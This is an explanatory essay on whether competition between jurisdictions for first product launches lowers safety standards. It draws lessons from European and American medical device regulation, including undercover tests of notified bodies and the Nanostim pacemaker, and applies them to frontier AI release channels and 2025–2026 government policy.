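# Competition between jurisdictions for first deployment: lessons from medical devices for frontier AI safety standards

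## What first deployment means and how devices and AI models reach a market

Companies that make risky products can usually choose where to sell them first, and governments differ in what they require before a sale. A jurisdiction that admits these products sooner may attract launches, and other governments may then relax their own rules to win them back. The history of medical devices can help show whether this happens, because for more than two decades Europe and the United States ran very different systems and manufacturers could choose which to approach first. Developers of frontier AI models now face a similar choice. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

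"First deployment" means the first time a company makes a product or an AI model available to users outside the company, and also the jurisdiction where that happens. "Regulatory arbitrage" means choosing where to launch, certify or operate in order to face weaker rules. A Californian firm that launches in California because its staff and customers live there is therefore not practising arbitrage, even if California's rules are lax.

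Arguments about arbitrage tend to combine several claims. The most modest is that differences in rules change which jurisdiction gets a product first (the launch-order effect). For example, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviews one comparison which found that 46 high-risk devices won approval in Europe about three years before the United States. Another claim is that riskier or less tested products go disproportionately to lenient jurisdictions (the selection effect). For instance, makers of heart valves with little trial data might launch in the lenient country while makers with strong data launched everywhere at once. A third claim is that a jurisdiction weakens its rules, or its application of them, to attract or keep launches (the standards effect). A health ministry would do this if it dropped a trial requirement after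 seeing manufacturers go to a neighboring country.

Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. Europeans could receive every new implant three years before Americans even if the implants were identical. A lenient country could also attract all the worst products without any other government changing its laws.

### Europe's device system under the directives

Before the 1990s each member state had its own certification and inspection procedures for medical devices, and European governments saw the differences as barriers to trade. In response, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993) set common requirements that member states could not add to. It applied from January 1995 until May 2021, when the stricter Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced it. A similar directive of 1990 covered powered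 implants such as pacemakers.

The Council of the European Communities sorted devices into four classes according to the vulnerability of the human body and the risks of the technology. For Class I, the lowest, manufacturers generally assessed their own products and declared that they complied. From Class IIa upwards they needed a notified body, an often private organisation that a European state designates, and the manufacturer pays, to check products against EU law. For Class IIa the notified body had to be involved at the production stage, and for Classes IIb and III it also had to review the design. Manufacturers could not sell Class III devices, the most critical, without explicit prior authorisation, which came from the notified body and did not have to come from a government department.

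Manufacturers could also choose between procedures. For a Class III device, a company could have the notified body audit its full quality system and examine the product's design, or it could submit a specimen for testing and add a check on production. Companies could follow harmonised standards, which were technical specifications written by private standards organisations. These standards were voluntary, but a device that met them was presumed to comply with the legal requirements they covered.

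The provision that matters most for competition between jurisdictions allowed a manufacturer needing a notified body to "apply to a body of his choice", provided the body's designation covered the task. A French company did not have to use a French body. The manufacturer and the body agreed the time limits for the assessment, and the resulting certificate lasted up to five years, with renewals of up to five more.

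Notified bodies reviewed manufacturers' paperwork and systems, according to *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety* (Harkin, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin. They read the manufacturer's documents on quality and risk management, inspected its sites and verified that the documentation and quality system were adequate. The manufacturer declared compliance, and the notified body agreed that the manufacturer could apply the CE marking. In Harkin's reading, this was not approval of the device. Confidentiality clauses protected the data behind the decision, so doctors and patients could not easily examine it.

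A device with the CE marking could be sold throughout the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The directive barred member states from creating "any obstacle" to its sale. This is a form of mutual recognition, in which a certificate or approval issued in one jurisdiction is valid in others. A country with demanding notified bodies therefore had to admit devices that a less demanding body elsewhere had passed.

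National authorities had some role before sale. They designated the notified bodies and could withdraw the designation. They also settled disputes about a device's class, and for high-risk devices they had 60 days to object to a proposed clinical trial. But their main powers over a particular product began once it was in use. Each state had to record and evaluate reports of malfunctions that had led, or might have led, to death or serious deterioration in health, a task known as vigilance. A state that found a CE-marked device dangerous could pull it from its own market under a safeguard clause. It then had to tell the Commission, which judged whether the measure was justified.

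### The two American routes

In the United States, a single government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices itself. Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, reports that some participants in a US Congress debate saw the European alternative as "slick and efficient", while others saw it as "opaque and patchy".

In the United States, about two-thirds of newly marketed devices were exempt from formal evaluation when Kramer and colleagues wrote, including most low-risk ones, such as stethoscopes. The rest have two main routes to market.

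The easier route is 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and notify the agency at least 90 days before marketing it. The Congressional Research Service (2013), which advises the US Congress, describes this route as much cheaper and quicker than the alternative, and clinical data are usually unnecessary. But if the predicate was never shown to help patients, equivalence to it is weak evidence that the new device will. The FDA can bar a device from use as a predicate, and by its own count it has barred 1,758 since 1976, most of them after 2012.

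Premarket approval (PMA) is the stricter route for high-risk devices. According to the FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*, the application must contain sufficient valid scientific evidence to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Comparison with an older product is not enough. In practice, applicants submit clinical studies and use them to discuss the device's benefits and risks.

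The gap with Europe was widest here, and it concerned what a company had to show. A coronary stent, for example, is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. It performs as intended if it goes in properly and keeps the artery open, but it benefits the patient only if it also does something such as prevent a heart attack, relieve pain or lengthen life. Engineering tests of the tube cannot show whether an open artery brings those benefits. That requires comparing patients who received the stent with similar patients who did not.

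Europe required devices to achieve "the performances intended by the manufacturer", with risks that were acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. But Harkin finds that manufacturers had to supply only clinical data, not evidence of clinical effectiveness. A company could meet the standard with a stent that reliably worked as intended, without showing that it improved patients' health.

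The American route falls short of a gold standard, though. Dhruva, Bero and Redberg, whose work Kramer and colleagues summarise, looked at 123 studies behind 78 heart and blood-vessel devices that won premarket approval between 2000 and 2007. Only 27% of the studies were randomised. Of the main outcomes they measured, 88% were surrogates, which stand in for outcomes such as survival. One example is whether the treated stretch of artery needed another procedure. About two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study.

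Few devices went through premarket approval (PMA). Between 2003 and 2007, companies sent the FDA 217 original PMA applications, compared with 13,199 submissions for low- and moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) route. In the same years, the agency cleared 228 submissions for devices in its highest risk class through 510(k), without the fuller PMA review. US requirements were therefore stricter than European ones mainly for devices that had to go through PMA. These were about 1% of newly marketed devices, though they included some of the implants that can do the most harm. For 510(k) devices, US and European requirements were more similar, and Kramer and colleagues report an average European lead of only about four months.

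### How a frontier model is released

A hip implant reaches patients through one kind of channel, a sale to a hospital, while a frontier AI model can reach people through several, which developers often open one at a time.

An AI model's path to market usually begins with internal use by the developer's own staff. This is not yet first deployment, because no outside user has access, but European law may still apply. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these duties can extend to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

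The developer may next give access to selected partners. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic shared Mythos with a group of organisations including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and later with the EU's cybersecurity agency, before releasing Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Partner access counts as first deployment because the partners are outside users. The developer picks them by name and can leave out whole countries.

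The general public mostly uses AI models through a website or phone app where people type requests. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model and receive answers. In both cases, the model stays on computers run by its developer or a cloud company, so the operator can refuse service to a country. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls on AI models in use, reports that OpenAI grants access according to a list of supported countries.

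A model's release channels do not always open in a market at the same time, so the place where it launched first can differ for developers and other users. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, developers in the EU and the US got the API at the same time, but the web app reached the EU 71 days late, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which compiled release dates for 375 models.

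The user may also be in a different country from the computer that runs the model. *Beyond Training* lists an Anthropic setting that lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere, and regional options from cloud companies, some of which do not cover every model. These settings help customers comply with local data rules, but they do little to stop someone determined to get around a restriction. A user can often get past a country block by routing the connection through another country.

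Hosted access can also end abruptly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Blocking access by country could not have satisfied an order based on nationality, and Anthropic switched the models off for every customer.

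An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware without asking the developer. The developer can exclude a country in the licence, but it cannot stop copies from crossing a border or recall them. The law firm Paul Weiss similarly warns that government action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. An open-weight model is therefore first deployed more or less everywhere at once.

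EU law nonetheless treats all these forms of release alike. Under the AI Act, a developer places a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include releasing a model through an API, a public repository, a cloud service or a physical copy. The device directive defined placing on the market in almost the same way, but excluded devices supplied for clinical trials.

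### Permission before release

Most jurisdictions require no licence before a developer releases a frontier model. The EU AI Act comes closest to device law where it requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems. General-purpose models fall under separate duties on documentation and risk (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026), and their developers do not need an authority's approval before release. The same paper describes the main US federal framework for AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as voluntary and without an approval requirement.

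China is the main exception. Providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file or register with local internet regulators, according to the news service MLex. The procedure is now routine. More than 700 products had completed filing by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025), and the regulator listed another 72 services in May 2026.

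The American position is harder to state than it was a year ago. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The export controls on Anthropic's models followed ten days later. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

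The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 launch. Still, two companies' experience over one summer does not establish a settled rule. At the end of September the government was again relying on voluntary commitments, this time from six companies, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

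## When competition for launches lowers safety standards

A company that can enter several markets has to weigh what it gains by starting in the one with the lightest requirements against what it risks there. Let R be the extra revenue from entering earlier, and C the cost of the evidence that the lenient market does not demand. Let p be the chance that a fault comes to light there, and D the damages, recall costs and lost sales that the company would then have to bear. The company launches first in the lenient place when

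R + C > p × D

Suppose that for an implant, R is €20 million, C is €8 million and D is €100 million. If the chance of a fault coming to light is 10%, the expected loss is €10 million, well below the gain of €28 million (R + C), so the company launches first in the lenient market. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is €30 million and the company does better to stay away. Differences in rules therefore do not necessarily lead companies to launch riskier products in the lenient market. But if courts there award little, D might be only €40 million. The expected loss on the riskier implant would then be €12 million, and the company would launch it there first.

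C also varies by company. Avoiding a trial requirement saves a great deal for a manufacturer with little data but almost nothing for one that has already run its trials. A selection effect is therefore most likely where evidence and liability are both weak. A launch-order effect can arise under much broader conditions, because makers of sound products also want three more years of sales. The saving may also be temporary, since a company that plans to enter the United States later will still need the American trial. But it can pay for that trial out of European revenue, or drop the plan if the product sells badly.

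### What the host government gains and loses

A government that relaxes its review gains fees, jobs and investment. Call this gain b. Let h be the added harm to people everywhere, after subtracting any benefit from getting useful products sooner, and let s be the share of that harm that falls on the government's own people. A government that cares only about its own people relaxes review when

b > s × h

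Suppose a state has 1.2% of the single market's population, roughly the share of Ireland or Slovakia. Certifying a device gains the state 1 unit of benefit and adds 40 units of harm, spread evenly across the market's population. The state bears 0.48 units of that harm, so it certifies the device for a net gain of 0.52. All the states together lose 39. A state that bore all 40 units of harm would refuse, as would a single authority deciding for the entire market. With these numbers, any state with less than 2.5% of the population gains by certifying.

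Mutual recognition is why s is so small for devices. Without it, the small state could admit the implant only to its own hospitals, and other governments would decide whether their patients could receive it. The certificate would also be worth much less to the manufacturer, so the state could earn less from issuing it.

Mutual recognition also gives strict states a reason to relax their standards. A state that refuses to certify an implant already certified elsewhere protects nobody, so its h is close to zero and almost any fee is worth having. A single lenient state can therefore put pressure on all the others, and a selection effect can turn into a standards effect. But if the new products are mostly good and the old review mostly caused delay, h is negative and relaxing the review was the right policy.

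AI harm can cross borders without any treaty or directive. A criminal in one country can use a model released in a second to attack a hospital in a third. If such harm fell evenly on the world's population, even the United States would bear only about 4% of it. Companies can also operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries, as Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out. A very large h weakens the incentive to relax standards. If the harm in the example were 10,000 instead of 40, the small state's share would be 120 and it would refuse. That incentive is therefore strongest for moderate, scattered harms, and for disasters that officials do not expect.

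The EU's AI Act also includes a form of mutual recognition. It provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a national authority supervises the testing of an AI system, and participation is to have the same legal effects across the Union. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers choose the authority with a reputation for leniency. This is still a forecast, and the Commission can issue guidelines to keep national practices consistent.

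### Shopping among certifiers

Europe's notified bodies faced a choice much like the small state's. A body's b was its fee, and its s was close to zero because patients bore the injuries and the body risked only lawsuits and the loss of its designation. The bodies still had some reason not to approve everything, because a certificate is worth buying only if the manufacturer's customers believe it. Undercover reporters later tested whether some of them would approve a fake hip implant.

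*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses how the owner of a product or idea chooses a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with owners and how much they care about quality for users. The chosen certifier studies the offering, decides whether to endorse it, and may demand changes to the price or design. Users then decide whether to buy. A tougher certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval makes users more willing to buy or to pay more.

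Lerner and Tirole find that owners of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, because a strong product has less need of a tough certifier's endorsement. This pattern is nearly the reverse of the selection effect. There is some evidence for it among standard-setting organisations, where technology companies agree on common specifications. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that owners of better standards chose friendlier organisations, and that friendlier organisations required fewer concessions.

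The result depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is. Engineers choosing a wireless standard probably do know, but a surgeon choosing an implant saw the same CE marking whichever body had certified it, apart from an identification number. A manufacturer that chose a stricter body could therefore hardly charge more for its implant. Without that reward, manufacturers in the model have a reason to avoid stricter bodies, which are more likely to refuse certification.

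A refusal harms a company less if it stays secret. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain why certifiers often don't name failed applicants. Applicants want to avoid the stigma. Secrecy also makes a certificate from a less prestigious certifier look suspect, since buyers cannot rule out that its holder failed elsewhere, and this strengthens the leading certifiers' market position. It also lets a refused applicant apply to a less prestigious certifier without disclosing the refusal.

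Reputation does similar work in a model of AI regulation by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt, whether or not they have enforced anything. Enforcement costs an amount c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. If x is the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who comply, a regulator that enforces is better off by

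−c − x(1 − y)v

This is always negative, so in the model regulators stop enforcing however severe the penalty for developers.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first rewards regulators for each unsafe developer they catch, but the rewards stop when developers behave, so this sustains only some safe development. The second lets users see each regulator's record and refuse systems overseen by a bad one. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so enforcement is worthwhile for regulators if it costs little enough. The model includes no rival jurisdictions, so a reviewer can become lax even without foreign competition if its income does not depend on doing the job well.

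### The Gujarat experiment

These are theories, and professional pride or the fear of being struck off might keep real certifiers from lowering their standards. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens in practice in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000.

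The sample covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
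- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little notice. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement cut such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

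The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the ones the regulator punished severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports thus improved behaviour mainly at plants that faced severe penalties. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

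The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of better pay or repeat checks. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment is strong evidence about reviewers who depend on their clients, but it did not test competition between governments, because the plants had one regulator and one set of limits throughout. Applying the result to medical devices also takes some care, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but nobody can check that quickly whether a hip implant will last fifteen years.

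Some proposals for AI would deliberately recreate a system in which companies choose their own reviewers. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a "regulatory market" in which governments set targets and license private regulators, which then compete to be chosen by AI companies.

### When large markets pull standards up

Competition between jurisdictions can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict rules and often found it cheaper to build every car that way. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) extends the idea to the European Union as the "Brussels effect" and sets out when it should occur. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to regulate and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that, unlike capital, cannot easily leave,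 such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to keep different standards for different markets.

When these conditions hold, companies follow the strict rule worldwide even if no other government adopts it. Exporters that have paid to comply may then lobby at home for the same rule, so that domestic competitors have to pay too. Bradford also doubts that races to the bottom are common, noting that businesses have not moved to pollution havens in large numbers.

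Car emissions offer the best evidence. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, analysed 129 countries over twenty years and found a race to the top among both rich and poor countries, driven by the rules of importing countries. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* likewise links developing countries' exports of cars and parts to strict markets with stricter standards at home. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California played at best a minor role when they examined what American states' rules cost businesses in pollution control overall between 1977 and 1994. A plausible reason is that a market's rules cover the emissions of cars sold there, but not the pollution from factories elsewhere that supply it.

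First deployment does not fit Bradford's last condition well. A device company can exploit different rules with a single version of an implant by selling it in the lenient market now and in the strict market three years later, after completing the trial in between. The strict standard protects patients in its own market, but not the people elsewhere who received the implant first. An AI developer usually trains a model once for the whole world, so a rule about training or testing may well spread, but the developer can still choose when to launch the service in each country.

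### A game between governments and AI companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, bring both directions into one account. They argue that governments and companies have to trade the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which every country has its own incompatible rules. As Lancieri and colleagues set it out, the game within one country runs as follows:

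1. The government decides whether to regulate. It may hold back because it expects little harm, because enforcement is expensive, or because companies have captured it.
2. If it regulates, companies comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the government tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad.
4. Companies facing rules they find too costly may leave the market.

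Either the country does not regulate, or it does and companies comply, partly evade the rules or withdraw. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would be worse for them than obeying, or when they fear that the government will escalate. Launching late, as companies usually do with devices, falls between complying and withdrawing.

Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results of this competition between countries. Many national regimes may coexist, while governments tolerate some arbitrage. Governments may harmonise their rules, by treaty or mutual recognition. One large market may impose its standard on everyone, as the EU did when its charger rule led Apple to adopt USB-C worldwide. Or the world may split into separate AI markets. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training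 data but cooperate selectively in others. They think the EU is unlikely to set the global standard for AI (the "Brussels effect") in the short to medium term, partly because Meta and Apple have held back products from Europe.

The framework helps sort cases, but it has no measured payoffs and cannot predict how often each result will occur. Its main example of a government turning permissive is President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several of the previous administration's safety measures. Lancieri and colleagues read the order as an invitation for companies to move to the United States. It could equally reflect the influence of companies already there, which would be regulatory capture without any competition for launches. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came from the same administration, so a government's position in this game can change quickly. Government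 concessions to particular AI firms are a more direct sign of competition than a general policy change.

### Conditions that favour a race down

The pressure to lower standards should be greatest where companies choose their reviewer and the reviewer depends on their fees for income. Budgets and contracts show how far it does. Sales figures give a rough measure of s, because a country bears little of the harm if people abroad use nearly all the products it approves. The pressure also depends on whether buyers can find out who approved a product, on what evidence, and who had refused it before. Companies and officials face fewer consequences for leniency when harm is slow or untraceable, and the usual time from launch to withdrawal gives some idea of how slow it is. A large, strict market counteracts these pressures only if companies must meet its standard before they sell anywhere, or lose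 something substantial by entering it late.

Even where all these conditions hold, they show only that a government had an incentive to lower its standards. Showing that it acted on that incentive requires evidence that companies took their launches elsewhere, that officials responded to the loss, and that a requirement, a deadline or the rate of refusals then changed. If the rules loosened before any launches moved, or because new evidence had shown an old test to be useless, the cause was probably something other than competition.

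## How manufacturers chose among Europe's notified bodies

In 2012 a company with a new hip implant could take it to any of Europe's 78 notified bodies designated for that kind of device. A reader pointed out in a letter responding to the BMJ article *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012) that Germany alone had 16 bodies. Three of them had names beginning with TÜV, but the reader explained that they were separate, competing companies with quite different policies for judging clinical data. A manufacturer could therefore choose between different standards within Germany.

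### From quotation to certificate

A manufacturer could start by asking several notified bodies for quotations. The bodies competed on price, speed and promised rates of success, according to a BMJ press release published by Medical Xpress as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). They charged between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate, and extra for annual checks.

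The cheapest quotations could hardly have paid for a thorough review. TÜV Austria's *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014), a notified body's reply to a Dutch television programme, puts the full assessment of a surgical mesh at 80 working hours or more. A fee of €2,750 would pay at most about €34 an hour for that work. Bodies charging so little were probably doing much less work, unless they underpriced the first assessment to win the annual checks that followed.

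The company could also ask how much clinical evidence each body would want. The directives left this largely to the body's discretion, according to *Medical Implants* (2012), a submission from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ to a UK parliamentary committee.

The company then applied to the body it preferred. The body read the documents and listed their faults, which the company corrected until the body issued a certificate or the company gave up. If a body refused, the company could "shop around and ask another", in the words of BBC News' *Medical device rules need 'drastic change' to protect patients*.

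The certificate opened the whole single market and eased entry to countries outside it, so one lenient body could expose patients on several continents to unsafe devices. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants* reports that Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore and much of Latin America admitted devices with less scrutiny, or none, if they already had European certification. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* cites a broadcaster's estimate that about 90% of the high-risk devices approved in Australia had been assessed in the EU.

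### What the law already forbade

The 1993 directive contained rules against some of this. Applicants had to declare in writing that they had not applied to another notified body for the same type of device or quality system. Notified bodies could not act as consultants to the manufacturers they assessed, and their pay could not depend on the result. From 2010, they also had to tell one another about certificates they had refused.

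The ban on parallel applications was weak because it covered only formal applications. A manufacturer could compare 14 bodies by telephone, learn which ones wanted a clinical trial, and truthfully sign the declaration when it applied to the easiest. It could also apply to a second body after the first had turned it down. A company that expected a refusal could withdraw before the decision, which left no refusal for the first body to report. (The MDR later tightened these rules.)

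Setting up separate companies was an easy way round the ban on consultancy. In Seoul, undercover reporters found three legally separate firms under one umbrella organisation. One carried out notified-body work across Asia and had certified more than 1,000 products for Europe, while the other two advised manufacturers on entering the European market.

The national authorities that designated the notified bodies were responsible for enforcement. ICIJ reports that by 2008 European Commission officials knew that bodies competing for business were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence.

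### The fake hip

In 2012 Deborah Cohen of the BMJ and reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* tested how lenient the notified bodies were. They invented the Changi TMH, a large metal-on-metal artificial hip modelled on one that its maker had recalled in 2010. Wear between the metal ball and metal socket of such a hip can release metal into the body. The Changi dossier stated that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions, so a careful reviewer would have found the reason to refuse it.

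The reporters posed as a Chinese manufacturer and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not say what form a study should take. An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business" in which bodies dropped their standards to attract work. Two Turkish bodies offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

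The reporters made the most progress with EVPU, a Slovak notified body. Its staff told them on hidden camera that its "price is good" and its work "very fast". EVPU was also willing to "cross the line" and give advice on the submission it was assessing. It then provisionally approved the hip's design, despite the data on metal ions.

Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says that the hip later won provisional approval in the Czech Republic too, and that the notified body varied its fee depending on whether the device passed. If so, the body broke the rule against pay that depends on results. An official of ITC, a Czech notified body, said that it was on the side of manufacturers and their products, "not on the side of patients".

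ITC also sold its services through partners abroad. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where staff of a firm called ITC in Asia in effect guaranteed that the hip would reach the European market. The firm's president said it was the "exclusive partner" of a Czech notified body. It had more than 1,000 clients and offered a "competitive" fee.

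EVPU declined to comment to the *Telegraph*, and ITC said it had complied with the law. A spokesman for SGS, another certification company, argued that the technical review would have found the problem and that the hip would not have received a CE marking.

SGS had a point, because both approvals were provisional and no body issued a certificate for the Changi hip. A real manufacturer would still have had to pass further checks, including a factory inspection. But the hip's fault was in its design, which EVPU had already accepted, and a factory inspection would not normally involve reviewing the design again. The test is good evidence that at least two bodies would approve a dangerous design even after being given the warning.

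The reporters' investigation is much weaker evidence about notified bodies in general. They did not choose the 14 bodies at random or take the hip through a full assessment at each one. But when companies can choose their reviewer, a few lenient bodies can approve devices that the rest would reject. Suppose that only two of the 78 bodies would have passed the Changi hip. If a public authority had assigned applications at random, the hip would have had a 2.6% chance of reaching one of them. A manufacturer free to choose could get the hip approved every time, provided it could tell from a few meetings which bodies were lenient, which the reporters had little trouble doing.

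The UK regulator already had concerns about variable standards and a lack of transparency, according to Channel 4's *Investigations question safety regulation of medical devices*. After the undercover investigation involving a fake hip, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, called the weakness in the system "worrying and completely unacceptable", according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations*.

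### The mandarin net

Two years later the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten presented netting from a bag of mandarin oranges to notified bodies as a new surgical mesh. Lenzer (2018), writing in the BMJ, credits this test with inspiring the Implant Files, the investigation of device safety that ICIJ published with 59 media partners in November 2018.

Schouten supplied a fake literature review and claimed that the net was equivalent to meshes already on sale. According to The Medical Republic, an Austrian notified body saw "no problem" with approving it. Real devices were often approved on the same grounds. EU regulators had no clinical data on an estimated 90% of the highest-risk devices, because notified bodies had judged them similar enough to existing products. That estimate comes from a 2016 email between German and Danish health officials, quoted in ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide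 As Governments Fail On Safety*.

TÜV Austria disputed the broadcast. It said it had found 14 faults in the documents and handed over a list of them at the filmed meeting. The documents lacked a risk file and any proof that the mesh met the directive's essential requirements. TÜV Austria said it had also asked for a sample several times without getting one, and that the fictitious company never commissioned the full assessment.

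The net is a weaker test than the hip because the Austrian body had raised objections and had not accepted the design. But the body said its objections were mostly about form, so a better forgery might have got further.

### Nanostim

Both undercover tests used invented products, but certifiers disagreed about a real one, the Nanostim pacemaker. A conventional pacemaker sits under the skin near the collarbone and sends electrical pulses to the heart through wires, which can break. Nanostim, made by the American company St. Jude Medical (now part of Abbott), was small enough to sit inside the heart and needed no wires.

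German bodies turned Nanostim down for lack of evidence, BBC News reported, but the British Standards Institution (BSI), a notified body in the UK, approved it. Nanostim received its CE marking in 2013. The only clinical study before the approval followed 33 patients for 90 days. The other test subjects were 30 sheep, according to ICIJ.

Problems appeared within months of the first British implant. In a European study, six of 147 patients suffered a perforated heart muscle and two died. St. Jude halted sales in 2014. According to Parmar (2015), in *St. Jude's Nanostim Leadless Pacer Still MIA in Europe*, a later analysis attributed the problems to the way doctors had implanted the device and not to the device itself. Whatever the cause, the original study of 33 patients was too small to measure the danger, because a rate of six in 147 would produce only one or two perforations in a group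 that size.

The batteries then began to fail. St. Jude had marketed Nanostim as having a battery life of up to 19 years. Maureen McCleave, the first British patient, was 77 when she received hers, and it stopped after about three years. Surgeons judged it too dangerous to remove, so they left it in her heart and fitted a conventional pacemaker.

Doctors implanted 1,423 Nanostims worldwide between 2013 and 2016, according to the review *Nanostim-leadless pacemaker* (2018). In October 2016 St. Jude stopped further implants because seven batteries, 0.5% of the total, had run down early. But many of the devices had not been implanted for long. At one German centre, six of 14 eventually failed, typically after 38 months, according to NEJM Clinician. Fourteen patients are too few to give a reliable failure rate for all Nanostims, but the result suggests that 0.5% was far too low.

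The German refusals did not keep Nanostim out of German hospitals, because BSI's certificate was valid there too. In November 2017 the German regulator, BfArM, published another urgent safety notice about the pacemaker, *Urgent Field Safety Notice for S1DLCP Nanostim Leadless Pacemaker* (2017).

BSI told the BBC it could not discuss the evidence because of "confidentiality requirements". Abbott said the approval rested on "strong performance and safety data" and that a follow-up study had assessed the device further after CE marking. The cardiologist Rita Redberg thought 90 days was far too short for an implant meant to last ten or twenty years.

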